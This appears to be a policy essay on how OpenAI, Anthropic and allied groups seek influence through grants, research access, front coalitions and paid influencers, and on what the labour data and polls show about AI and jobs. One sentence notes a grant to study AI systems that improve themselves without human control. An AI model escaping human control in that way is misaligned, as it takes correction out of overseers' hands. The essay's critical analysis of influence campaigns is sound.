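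Martin Peers of The Information thought the promise of independence was irrelevant because TBPN had never been the kind of show to investigate OpenAI. If he is right, the acquisition removed little scrutiny of the company. Altman said he did not expect the presenters "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). Anyone could check this by comparing how often the show criticised OpenAI and invited its critics before and after April. OpenAI has been open about owning the show, so viewers can take that into account.

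### The grants and the workshop

OpenAI named the winners of its policy grants on 17 August. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for the company's models. The average cash grant is about $71,000, and the cash total is close to what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value and get researchers used to its products.

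OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to say which proposals in the company's paper they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Critics could apply, but their work had to address OpenAI's proposals. Someone who wanted to study antitrust enforcement or developers' liability, which the paper leaves out, would have had to connect the subject to one of its twenty ideas.

OpenAI does not appear to have picked the grant winners for their loyalty. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the conservative American Enterprise Institute will work with the liberal Urban Institute. Another grant went to the Institute for Security and Technology, which published the critical markup of OpenAI's June blueprint. The institute will develop ways to recognise and respond to AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

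Several projects deal with gaps in the paper:

| Grantee | What it will study |
|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute and Urban Institute | Which signs of job disruption should lead to which policies |
| Progressive Policy Institute | "Livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes |
| Tax Foundation | How AI could shift tax revenue, and which taxes might replace it |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | Social wealth funds compared with employee and pension ownership |
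| Centre for European Policy Studies | Who gains from AI in Europe, and adaptive safety nets |

The Tax Foundation project shows how OpenAI's choice of grantee can affect the findings of research it funds, even if it gives the grantee no instructions. The think tank will judge taxes by their neutrality, simplicity, transparency, stability and economic efficiency, and consider effects such as innovation and competitiveness. These are respectable criteria, but they do not include whether a tax falls on rich or poor people. A think tank that specialised in inequality would probably have included that, and might have ranked the same taxes differently.

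The grants are probably too small to make a large think tank dependent on OpenAI, though the hope of another grant can discourage criticism. OpenAI published the full list of recipients, and the Progressive Policy Institute repeated the news on its website in *PPI in Semafor* (2026), so readers can take the funding into account.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*. The grants are unrestricted, so the Foundation does not choose what the recipients work on. But its board largely overlaps with the company's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said that this "does not speak to independent decision-making", in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI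 Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

OpenAI had planned its Washington workshop long before it published the paper. *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals and show off products* (Albergotti, July 2025) described the workshop as a hub for the company's policy ambitions and a showroom where policymakers and nonprofits could learn to use its tools.

It opened in mid-May. The three events in its first week were training sessions for high-school students, older adults and veterans, according to OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*. OpenAI had also held talks in Washington on data centres, the workforce and the future of journalism. It later offered Washington journalists a class on using ChatGPT to cover the midterms, described in its *ChatGPT 201 For Midterms*, and in September trained charitable funders.

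This teaching is useful, and attendees know who is providing it. But it is more like Albergotti's showroom than the discussions of industrial policy that OpenAI promised in April. An OpenAI representative told Albergotti that "our technology is our best advocate". The teaching may still influence policy, since a regulator who uses ChatGPT every day may come to see it as an ordinary office tool.

OpenAI also employs its own policy writers. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) launched a blog for the company's new Strategic Futures team, which studies how to prevent AI from concentrating power. He writes that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy. A disclaimer says that posts represent only their authors' views, so OpenAI gets credit for hosting the argument without being bound by it.

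### Economic research and the companies' data

AI companies have data on how people use their products that outside economists cannot easily get. Government surveyors can ask employers whether they use AI, but OpenAI can see how often people use ChatGPT, for which tasks, and how this changes when a better model comes out. Economists need such records to tell whether people are using AI to help with their work or to do parts of it for them.

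Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the company's economics team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The account comes from a WIRED investigation that December, in which four sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that at least two members of the team had left, as Landymore also reported.

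OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Shortly after Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said in a memo that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on hard subjects. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes the memo. Kwon's view is reasonable for a company that may cause the problems it studies, but if OpenAI waited for a solution before publishing bad news, the worst news would take the longest to come out.

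The four sources and the farewell message are good evidence that some staff felt pressure, but weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed any particular finding. The team's place in the company adds to the concern, because its head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, answered to Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. Unless that has changed, Lehane oversees OpenAI's political strategy, its talk show and its research on whether AI destroys jobs.

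In June 2026 OpenAI started the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside economists access to some of its data. Each project gets $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, a total of $70,000 over six months. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) suggests ten subjects, including job displacement, workers' and firms' bargaining power, and market concentration. It would probably have left those out if it wanted only favorable findings. In August OpenAI named the first researchers, who include economists from Chicago, Berkeley, Columbia and Harvard.

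The researchers work under a non-disclosure agreement. They keep control of study design and analysis, but they have to coordinate publication through an OpenAI review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three checks are normal when researchers handle private data, but "appropriate context" is vague. If an economist found that companies hire 8% fewer junior staff after they adopt ChatGPT, OpenAI could not change the figure, but it could ask her to add that hiring rose elsewhere, or to wait for a second study. The request for proposals does not specify who decides if she refuses. A contract that let her publish after 60 days, with or without OpenAI's agreement, would remove most of the doubt.

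Anthropic started a similar programme in mid-2025. It planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. In July 2026 it moved to much larger grants with a $200 million fund, which it describes in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

| Programme | Money | Questions | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
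| OpenAI policy grants | $1 million for 14 projects, plus credits | Ideas in OpenAI's paper | Mostly the grantees' own | Results due in 2027 |
| OpenAI Research Exchange | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month per project | OpenAI's ten subjects, or others that fit | OpenAI usage data under a non-disclosure agreement | Through an OpenAI review |
| Anthropic's 2025 grants | $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in credits | Anthropic's list, or others | Help with its Economic Index | Findings to be shared within six months |
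| Anthropic's 2026 fund | $200 million, mostly in grants of $5 million to $30 million | Five priorities, others welcome | Mostly new trials and pilots | Lessons to be shared publicly at key stages |

Anthropic does better at sharing data. It regularly publishes figures from its Economic Index, which, according to the programme's page, tracks how people use its Claude models. Economists who think the company has misread those figures can redo the analysis without asking permission, but they cannot check what it leaves out, because Anthropic decides what to release.

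The two companies are more alike in how they choose research questions. Anthropic wants researchers to test policies from its own Economic Policy Framework, much as OpenAI required applicants to start from its paper. The fund's priorities include retraining, income support, guaranteed jobs and ways for workers to share in AI's profits. Almost all concern how society should adapt to AI, and none concerns whether companies should introduce it more slowly. But Anthropic also offers to pay for comparisons of taxes on computing power, automation and corporate profits, any of which could cost it money.

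Anthropic's grants are large enough that they could make research centres less independent, a problem that OpenAI's smaller grants mostly avoid. If the average grant were $20 million, the fund would support ten projects. Large trials of income support are expensive, and few other funders would pay for them, so this money could produce evidence that governments badly need. But a research centre that received $20 million from one company might hesitate to criticise it, and other centres might adjust their plans in the hope of getting a grant.

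Companies' programmes can also overlap. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* lists a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, one of OpenAI's grantees, among the fellows. This is no sign of misconduct, but it leaves parliaments with fewer experts on AI and jobs who have no links to the industry.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

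Unlike the think tanks and economists in these programmes, who know who is paying them, some child-safety groups in California did not know who was behind a coalition that asked for their support.

OpenAI's interest in the underlying policy was public. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced that it and OpenAI were backing the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The two had promoted competing ballot measures. The new measure would require AI companies to use age checks and would ban advertising aimed at children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed a similar bill the year before, and that Governor Newsom vetoed it.

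Three OpenAI lawyers had set up the coalition's political committee the day before the announcement, according to Mysterium VPN's company blog, which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Standard. The sponsors later put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March and asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. Neither its messages to them nor the marketing on its website mentioned OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*.

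The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The exact amount is unclear, though OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the act. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading" and that learning the truth was "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's questions by publication. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area story which reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, wording that would have led viewers to take OpenAI for one member among many.

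At least two groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning who funded it, according to Wikiwand's article on the coalition. Their withdrawal is some of the clearest evidence that disclosure changes decisions. The coalition's policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial", had not changed, so the groups were objecting to the funder or to the coalition's concealment of it.

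OpenAI has argued elsewhere that the public should know who funds advocacy. It subpoenaed Encode and other small groups that criticised its restructuring, and its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. By that standard, the coalition's first email should have named OpenAI.

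### Build American AI and its influencers

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, runs advertisements about policy rather than candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Together with Leading the Future, it ran a $10 million campaign for preemption.

In 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the group was also paying social media influencers. Some were encouraged to say that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. According to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026), the campaign also sought left-of-centre influencers whose followers were interested in "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content, and the adverts did not disclose who funded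 them.

A follower who sees a parenting influencer worry about China has no reason to suspect that a political group paid for the post. An advert naming the group might persuade fewer people. Lorenz established that the group was concealing its role, but it is much harder to find out whether any followers changed their minds.

In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had run several anonymous accounts on X. Days earlier, OpenAI had said in a statement that groups advocating on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing" (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI employees had pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship at a tense meeting in May.

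Transformer also reported that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI within the network, described the relationship differently. He wrote in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Leading the Future's two leaders rather than with him. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

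Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Greg Brockman. Leamer says Leading the Future funds his group, Build American AI, and the Brockmans are among Leading the Future's main donors. Their money could therefore have reached Build American AI indirectly, and OpenAI's statement about donations would still be accurate. The public cannot confirm this because the nonprofit's donor list is private. Lehane has acknowledged that he advised on setting up the super PAC but says he is no longer involved.

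The evidence that the network ran a fake news site is weaker. In spring 2026 a reporter named "Michael Chen" emailed Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was a bot and that his publication, The Wire by Acutus, used AI to write its articles, some of which attacked the industry's critics. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site published 94 articles, almost all favourable to causes and companies that the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs represents.

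Johnston connected the site to the super PAC Leading the Future through Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus, who wrote two of the only four posts on X that had shared its articles. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* explains that Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC. Hynes's posts are suggestive, but a public relations firm has many clients, and none of this evidence shows a payment from the super PAC. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun", but Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from it.

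Critics have made similar claims about Anthropic. In September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Readers of those warnings have the same interest in knowing who paid for them, although donations from allies are not donations from Anthropic, and many donors worried about AI long before the company existed.

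## What AI companies tell the public about jobs, and what the public believes

OpenAI changed its account of what AI will do to jobs several times between October 2025 and November 2026, but throughout that period it proposed wider access to AI as one of the remedies.

### OpenAI's changing message

OpenAI recommended access to AI before it said much about jobs. In August 2025, *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025) called for free, useful AI tools for everyone but mentioned job security only in passing.

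OpenAI's workforce blueprint, *AI at Work* (2025), followed two months later. In the foreword, chief economist Ronnie Chatterji admitted that some jobs would disappear but concluded that AI was so far "more enabler than replacer". He relied heavily on an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that people mostly used the chatbot to find information, get practical guidance and write. About a third of their messages concerned work.

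Those conversations help show how people use ChatGPT, but they are poor evidence of whether it replaces workers. If a firm doesn't hire a graduate because a model now drafts its reports, she does not appear in the data. OpenAI also cites Pennsylvania's state government, which found that ChatGPT saved its employees an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour workday. A department could use that time to do more work or to manage with fewer people.

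Chatterji also cited less reassuring evidence about jobs. OpenAI's best models matched or beat human professionals on about half the tasks in GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable work, and a Stanford working paper found some harm to the employment of people early in their careers. He wrote that if these trends sped up, graduates could lose entry-level jobs faster than new jobs appeared.

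OpenAI mainly proposed training, much of which it would provide itself. It promised to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030 through certificates in using ChatGPT, and it was building a jobs platform to match them with employers. It also wanted public money for businesses that adopt AI, including access to federal innovation funds worth more than $4 billion a year.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) makes a broader case for access. It describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. As evidence, it reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. OpenAI infers that power users can produce more valuable work, but the figure doesn't measure what they produce or earn.

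Early that year Lehane also wrote *How to Win as an AI Populist*, in a personal capacity, to advise midterm candidates. He told them to avoid two camps: "accelerationists", who trust the market to sort everything out, and "doomer elites", who predict that AI will wipe out 20% of jobs and want a small group to control it. He forecast that without new policies the economy might grow while working people kept losing ground, but he cited no labour market data for this.

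Besides training, he proposed guaranteeing every American access to a basic level of AI before 2030. The country would aim for a "participation economy" with a target income of $147,000, which he considered roughly enough for a secure middle-class life. AI companies would share real-time data on productivity, and states would loosen licensing rules so that, for example, a union electrician could do some engineering work on a house.

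Lehane also imagined the public owning about a third of a new type of company. At OpenAI's spring valuation of $852 billion, a third of the company would be worth $284 billion, nearly seven times the value of the 5% stake that Altman later suggested for the government. Lehane cited OpenAI as a precedent, saying about 30% of the business had gone to its foundation. But the Foundation's stake was 26% at the restructuring, and the Foundation is a private charity, so the public does not elect its board or receive its dividends.

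By April OpenAI was warning that AI could disrupt entire industries, and it added taxes, a wealth fund and automatic benefits to its proposed remedies. Its tone was calmer in September. *The Participation Economy* (2026), its report for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, describes a future in which people direct teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In that future, a nurse or mechanic could turn an idea into a product without first hiring engineers.

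OpenAI's main evidence comes from Codex, its coding agent. In December 2025 almost none of the sampled users had asked for work that would take a person more than eight hours, but by May 2026 over 25% had. A model estimated these times, and OpenAI points out that the figures describe requests rather than finished work. It is also unclear from them whether an agent did work that someone would otherwise have been paid for or work that nobody would have attempted. OpenAI expects agents to do a good deal of work that nobody would have attempted, with cheaper code and analysis leading to more output rather than shorter hours.

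Chatterji had offered reassurance by describing office use in 2025 as "more ask than task". That description does not fit the September data on individual accounts, in which OpenAI classified 45% of work messages as "doing" and 32% as "asking". The two datasets may differ too much to show a trend.

OpenAI warned the ministers that entry-level routes into certain professions could weaken, and that some workers might direct agents while agents managed other workers. It proposed a useful test for employers of whether a system lets people start and decide more things or mainly helps the institution monitor and control them. But its sample national strategy consists largely of access, training, new apprenticeships, infrastructure and government purchases of AI, with no new tax, wealth fund or automatic benefit. OpenAI referred ministers to the April paper for its wider ideas, although governments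 set taxes and so would have been a natural audience for that paper's more expensive proposals.

The day after the midterms, Lehane (2026) published *2028*, which compared the next presidential election with the 1932 election that brought Franklin Roosevelt and the New Deal. He mentioned, without endorsing them, predictions "by some" that AI would wipe out up to half of professional roles. He wrote that candidates should put people back in control by helping them use AI rather than shielding them from it.

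He had already sent a version of it as a memo to about six potential candidates and several members of Congress, according to IT之家's *OpenAI喊话2028美大选候选人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. He asked candidates five questions in the memo, on subjects including taxes and jobs, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (2026). Like the April paper, the memo asked politicians to work out who should pay.

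Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the essay "ahistorical at best and harmful at worst" (reproduced in AI Now Institute, *Press Archives*). She objected that a private company was using the New Deal, an example of the state serving the public, to argue for policies that would benefit the company. *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, adds that the original New Deal protected workers and limited corporate power, while it is less clear how Lehane would hold AI companies responsible for economic disruption. This objection is stronger than Brennan's, because a company can benefit from a policy that is also good for workers.

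Brennan also noticed that OpenAI's rhetoric had moved far from its 2025 agenda of faster development and fewer regulatory barriers. OpenAI still proposes access to AI, the remedy that most directly brings it users. Access can help people who would otherwise fall behind colleagues who use AI. But most ChatGPT users already pay nothing, so many displaced workers will face an obstacle other than access.

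Qualifications are a likely obstacle. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification. Someone who studies for a nursing licence with a chatbot's help still has to obtain the licence. Lehane's licensing proposal addresses this obstacle more directly than access to AI does. However, another of his examples, letting home health workers deliver primary care, would raise questions about patient safety.

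### What the other developers say

Anthropic has given the bleakest forecast, Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs, but it has also offered remedies. In October 2025 it published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a list of policy options that become more drastic as the assumed disruption gets worse. The list starts with training grants and tax incentives for keeping and retraining staff. For more severe disruption, it includes help for displaced workers, a tax on computing power or on the text that models generate, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

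Most of Anthropic's options have a counterpart in OpenAI's April paper. The main difference is that Anthropic matched them to how bad things might get, while OpenAI did this only for its safety net. The tax on computing or generated text would fall directly on Anthropic's own product.

Microsoft's message has been more reassuring, at least through LinkedIn, the professional network it owns. LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026), a January press release, said the global labour market "rotates, not retreats" and highlighted 1.3 million new jobs. It also put hiring about 20% below its pre-pandemic level, which seems at odds with that slogan. LinkedIn's accompanying *Labor Market Report* (2026) advised employers to train staff in AI and said AI skills were growing 3.4 times faster at organisations with LinkedIn Learning, the company's own training product. Employers that buy such courses may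 already have been more interested in AI.

The heads of Google and Meta have also stressed adaptation. Google's Sundar Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that AI would change some jobs and that people who learned to use it would do better. In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone a personal AI with the aim of automating all valuable work, which he attributed to others in the industry. His argument resembles OpenAI's participation economy, and in both, everyone would use the company's own product.

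Several of these companies support RAISE US, a nonprofit for retraining workers. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it in June 2026, and it started with more than $500 million. Its main partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). The group plans to test training schemes and is exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people in work. It promises in its launch statement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026), to measure success by whether workers find and keep good jobs, which is a more demanding measure than how many people complete an AI course.

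### Why a seller might sound alarmed or reassuring

Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year. A company that expects AI to save a fifth of her time might pay up to $12,000 a year for it, while one that expects AI to do her whole job might pay nearly $60,000. Investors will therefore notice a forecast of mass replacement, because it implies a market up to five times as large.

Reassurance helps companies with other audiences. Employees who think AI will assist them are less likely to resist it at work, and legislators who expect a gentle transition have less reason to tax AI or slow it down. A company can use both messages by warning about the distant future and reassuring people about the present, as OpenAI roughly did in its 2025 blueprint.

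Warnings about job losses can also backfire on AI companies, even if they are meant only as marketing. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026), an article about the former White House adviser David Sacks, quotes the complaint that "Dario and Sam" had begun to retreat from their claims of massive job loss, but that "the damage to public trust is done". The context was a proposal for the government to take large stakes in AI companies. A political strategist quoted in AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race* used Amodei's forecast to urge Democrats to campaign against the excesses of big technology companies.

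An AI company's interest in selling its products is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't determine whether they are true. The same applies to the motives of the industry's opponents. According to Stanciuc, Lehane's memo claims that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations spreading the message that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. Even if they did, data centres may still raise bills, and OpenAI implicitly accepts that possibility by asking that data centres pay their own way.

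A claim with a number and a deadline is easier to check. Amodei first made his forecast in May 2025, so by mid-2030 anyone will be able to see whether half of entry-level white-collar jobs have gone. The prediction that "some jobs will disappear" will almost certainly come true, but it would fit both a mild adjustment and a disaster.

### What the labour market shows

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published in November 2026 by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That was about 1.5 million, or 4.5%, fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

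The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. If a firm with 100 office staff loses ten a year to retirement and other jobs and replaces only eight, it shrinks its workforce by 2% without dismissing anyone. The people who would have filled the other two posts may take different work or stay in education, so the unemployment rate may hardly change.

The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and the total expected from a trend, so it depends on the trend assumed. If white-collar job growth had slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year for seven years, for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected total would be about 700,000 lower and nearly half the gap would disappear. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

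The timing also suggests that AI did not start the job losses. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Few employers could have reorganised around a chatbot that quickly. These industries kept increasing their output as they shed jobs. Automation would raise output per worker, but so would dismissing surplus staff from a hiring boom. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists both explanations, along with efforts to streamline operations.

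Comparing industries gives better evidence for AI's role. In industries where AI use was widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. High interest rates do not easily explain this difference because they affect many industries, although they may hurt technology companies more than others. The decline is modest so far. If entry-level jobs normally made up 30% of postings, an 8% decline would reduce their share to 27.6%.

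Job postings are an imperfect measure of employment, though, because an employer that expects AI to replace juniors can stop advertising for them long before it does. Guy Berger of the Burning Glass Institute told S&P Global (2025) in December that there was some evidence of AI affecting entry-level work but that it was "unclear how much it matters in aggregate". The November report adds to the evidence of an effect but does less to settle how much it matters. The researchers are more cautious than the report's subtitle, which describes "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers" (Burning Glass Institute, *All Research*).

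Part of the white-collar slump may reflect a wider slowdown that growth in health care concealed. The New York City Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* found that health care and social assistance was the only sector with significant job gains during 2025, both in the city and nationally. Employment in the rest of the economy fell.

Some manual workers have done better. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, discusses another Burning Glass analysis, which found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees had shrunk. AI could have narrowed the gap by mainly affecting office work, but a surplus of graduates or strong demand for tradespeople could also have done so.

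None of this evidence supports a claim that AI has already destroyed 1.5 million jobs, and it does not refute Amodei's forecast, which has years left to run. It does weaken the reassurance in OpenAI's 2025 blueprint, because a technology can help the people who use it while reducing employers' demand for newcomers. RAISE US published these findings even though AI companies fund it, but its interest in retraining matches what those companies recommend.

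Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. In April, OpenAI also suggested expanding care work, but Sperling makes job creation the main goal. He argues that workers get better wages and conditions when employers have to compete for them, which neither a wealth fund cheque nor an AI subscription would achieve.

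### What the public believes

In August 2024, well before OpenAI published its paper, 64% of US adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

Two years later the public was uneasy about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which is a separate fear from losing a job.

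Our World in Data compared five differently worded surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and the title summarises the result. Wording can change a poll's result considerably, but because these surveys agree, one badly phrased question cannot explain the public's pessimism.

In his November essay, Lehane reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development and 24% favour a pause. The 66% includes 53% of voters who want stronger safeguards and oversight, so only 13% support development without stronger safeguards. In the same poll, 77% of voters want either stronger safeguards or a pause. Lehane does not give the question wording or the sample size.

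Read this way, his results fit the AP-NORC poll quite well. Many people seem to want AI development to continue, but more slowly and under tighter control. The results also help explain why OpenAI began calling for "speed limits" that autumn, although the company gave safety reasons for them.

Poll results differ more on how much voters care about AI. Lehane cites a poll in which 65% said AI would be important to their choices in 2026. But when McGuire consulted Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to Americans for *The Coming AI Backlash*, AI was not on it. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem themselves, and few think of AI before prices or immigration. It is easier to say yes when a pollster asks directly whether AI is important. Gallup's list may also count worry about AI under other issues, such as jobs or the cost of electricity.

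Lehane expects opinion to improve as people get used to the technology. He says about half the country uses AI several times a week, and that frequent users trust it more than others do. But people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it, so the difference does not show that use creates trust. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than a billion by September 2026, but the American public was still negative about AI that autumn.

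### Whether the campaigns changed minds

In April, AFP described polls in which Americans doubted AI's benefits, and the autumn surveys show no sign that the industry had persuaded them. But the polls asked different questions, so comparing their results would not measure a change in opinion. The companies' messages might also have kept opinion from getting worse.

Even identical polls would be unlikely to detect a small effect. If a pollster surveys 1,000 people in April and another 1,000 in October, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four percentage points. If 5% of adults heard about OpenAI's paper and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, national opinion would move by only half a point.

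A larger shift in public opinion would be hard to attribute to the companies' messages. Between April and October, Anthropic announced a model with alarming hacking abilities, employers hired fewer junior workers, and communities fought over data centres. By early October, according to Lehane, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres. The industry's own groups also promoted different policies, with Leading the Future favouring light rules and the Anthropic-funded Public First Action favouring stricter ones. All of this happened across the whole country at the same time, so there is no comparison group that experienced everything except the companies' messages.

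A randomised experiment could test whether OpenAI's messages about jobs change public opinion. Researchers could randomly assign 4,000 adults to four equal groups. The first would read OpenAI's warning about jobs, the second its description of a participation economy, and the third the same description with no mention of OpenAI. The fourth would read something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same questions about taxing AI companies and slowing development, and answer them again a month later to show whether any effect lasted. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the company's name matters.

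But such an experiment would measure only how the messages affect ordinary readers. Lehane's November memo went to about half a dozen people who might run for president. If one of them adopted his "third path", OpenAI could gain more than it would from a shift of several points in a national poll.
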